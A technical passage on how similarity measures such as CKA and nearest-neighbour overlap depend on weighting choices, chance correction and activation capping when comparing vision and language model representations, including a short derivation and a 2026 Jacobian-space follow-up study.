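Shuffling gives every measure a zero point that isn't arbitrary, because unrelated models have a definite chance score, but it gives no reason to prefer one measure's weights to another's. If the four small networks received 1,000 photographs, evenly divided among the four kinds, the chance score would be close to zero and calibration would hardly change their scores. D would still be more similar to A than C is under CKA, and less similar under CKA on whitened activations.

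The choice of weights can reverse a trend even after correcting for chance. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activations before scaling each activation vector to length one. When Shi and colleagues did the same and subtracted the chance score, similarity to vision models rose with model size in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ language models, with rank correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without capping, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. A few extreme activations can dominate the distances between vectors, so capping affects neighbour overlap too.

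The criteria that Shi and colleagues ordered don't avoid this problem, because all those in the table are based on the same distances. A and C differ even in their nearest neighbours, although an invertible linear transformation turns one into the other.

Some comparisons, however, come out the same under many weightings. Suppose we weight the directions of A, B and C by any rule that never gives a stronger direction less weight than a weaker one. Let a, b and c be the weights for eigenvalues of 16, 4 and 1. Using CKA's formula with these weights, the numerator is a² + 2bc for A and B, and b² + 2ac for A and C, while the denominator is the same for both pairs. The difference between the numerators is

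(a − b)(a + b − 2c),

which is never negative. So A is at least as similar to B as it is to C under every such rule, and we don't have to justify a particular one. The same can't be said of C and D, whose order depends on the rule.

Two vision models or two language models are more alike than a vision model and a language model. This result is fairly robust, since it holds for neighbour overlap, CKA and rank correlation, and for neighbour overlap the gap persists in larger sets. The claim that models become more alike as they grow is less robust, because it can depend on the layers, the number of neighbours, the captions and the treatment of extreme activations.

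These measures still depend heavily on variance, so a stronger test would take its weights from something else. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) takes them from the effect on a model's output. For each word, or each class in an image classifier, it finds the direction in activation space that most increases the model's tendency to output that word or class. A single rotation fitted on some of the words mostly aligns these directions between vision and language models. In one experiment, the researchers rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. This changed which object the model reported in that region. The result suggests that the agreement doesn't depend on variance alone, but the second model had also learned from text, so the experiment is weaker evidence about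 models trained only on images.
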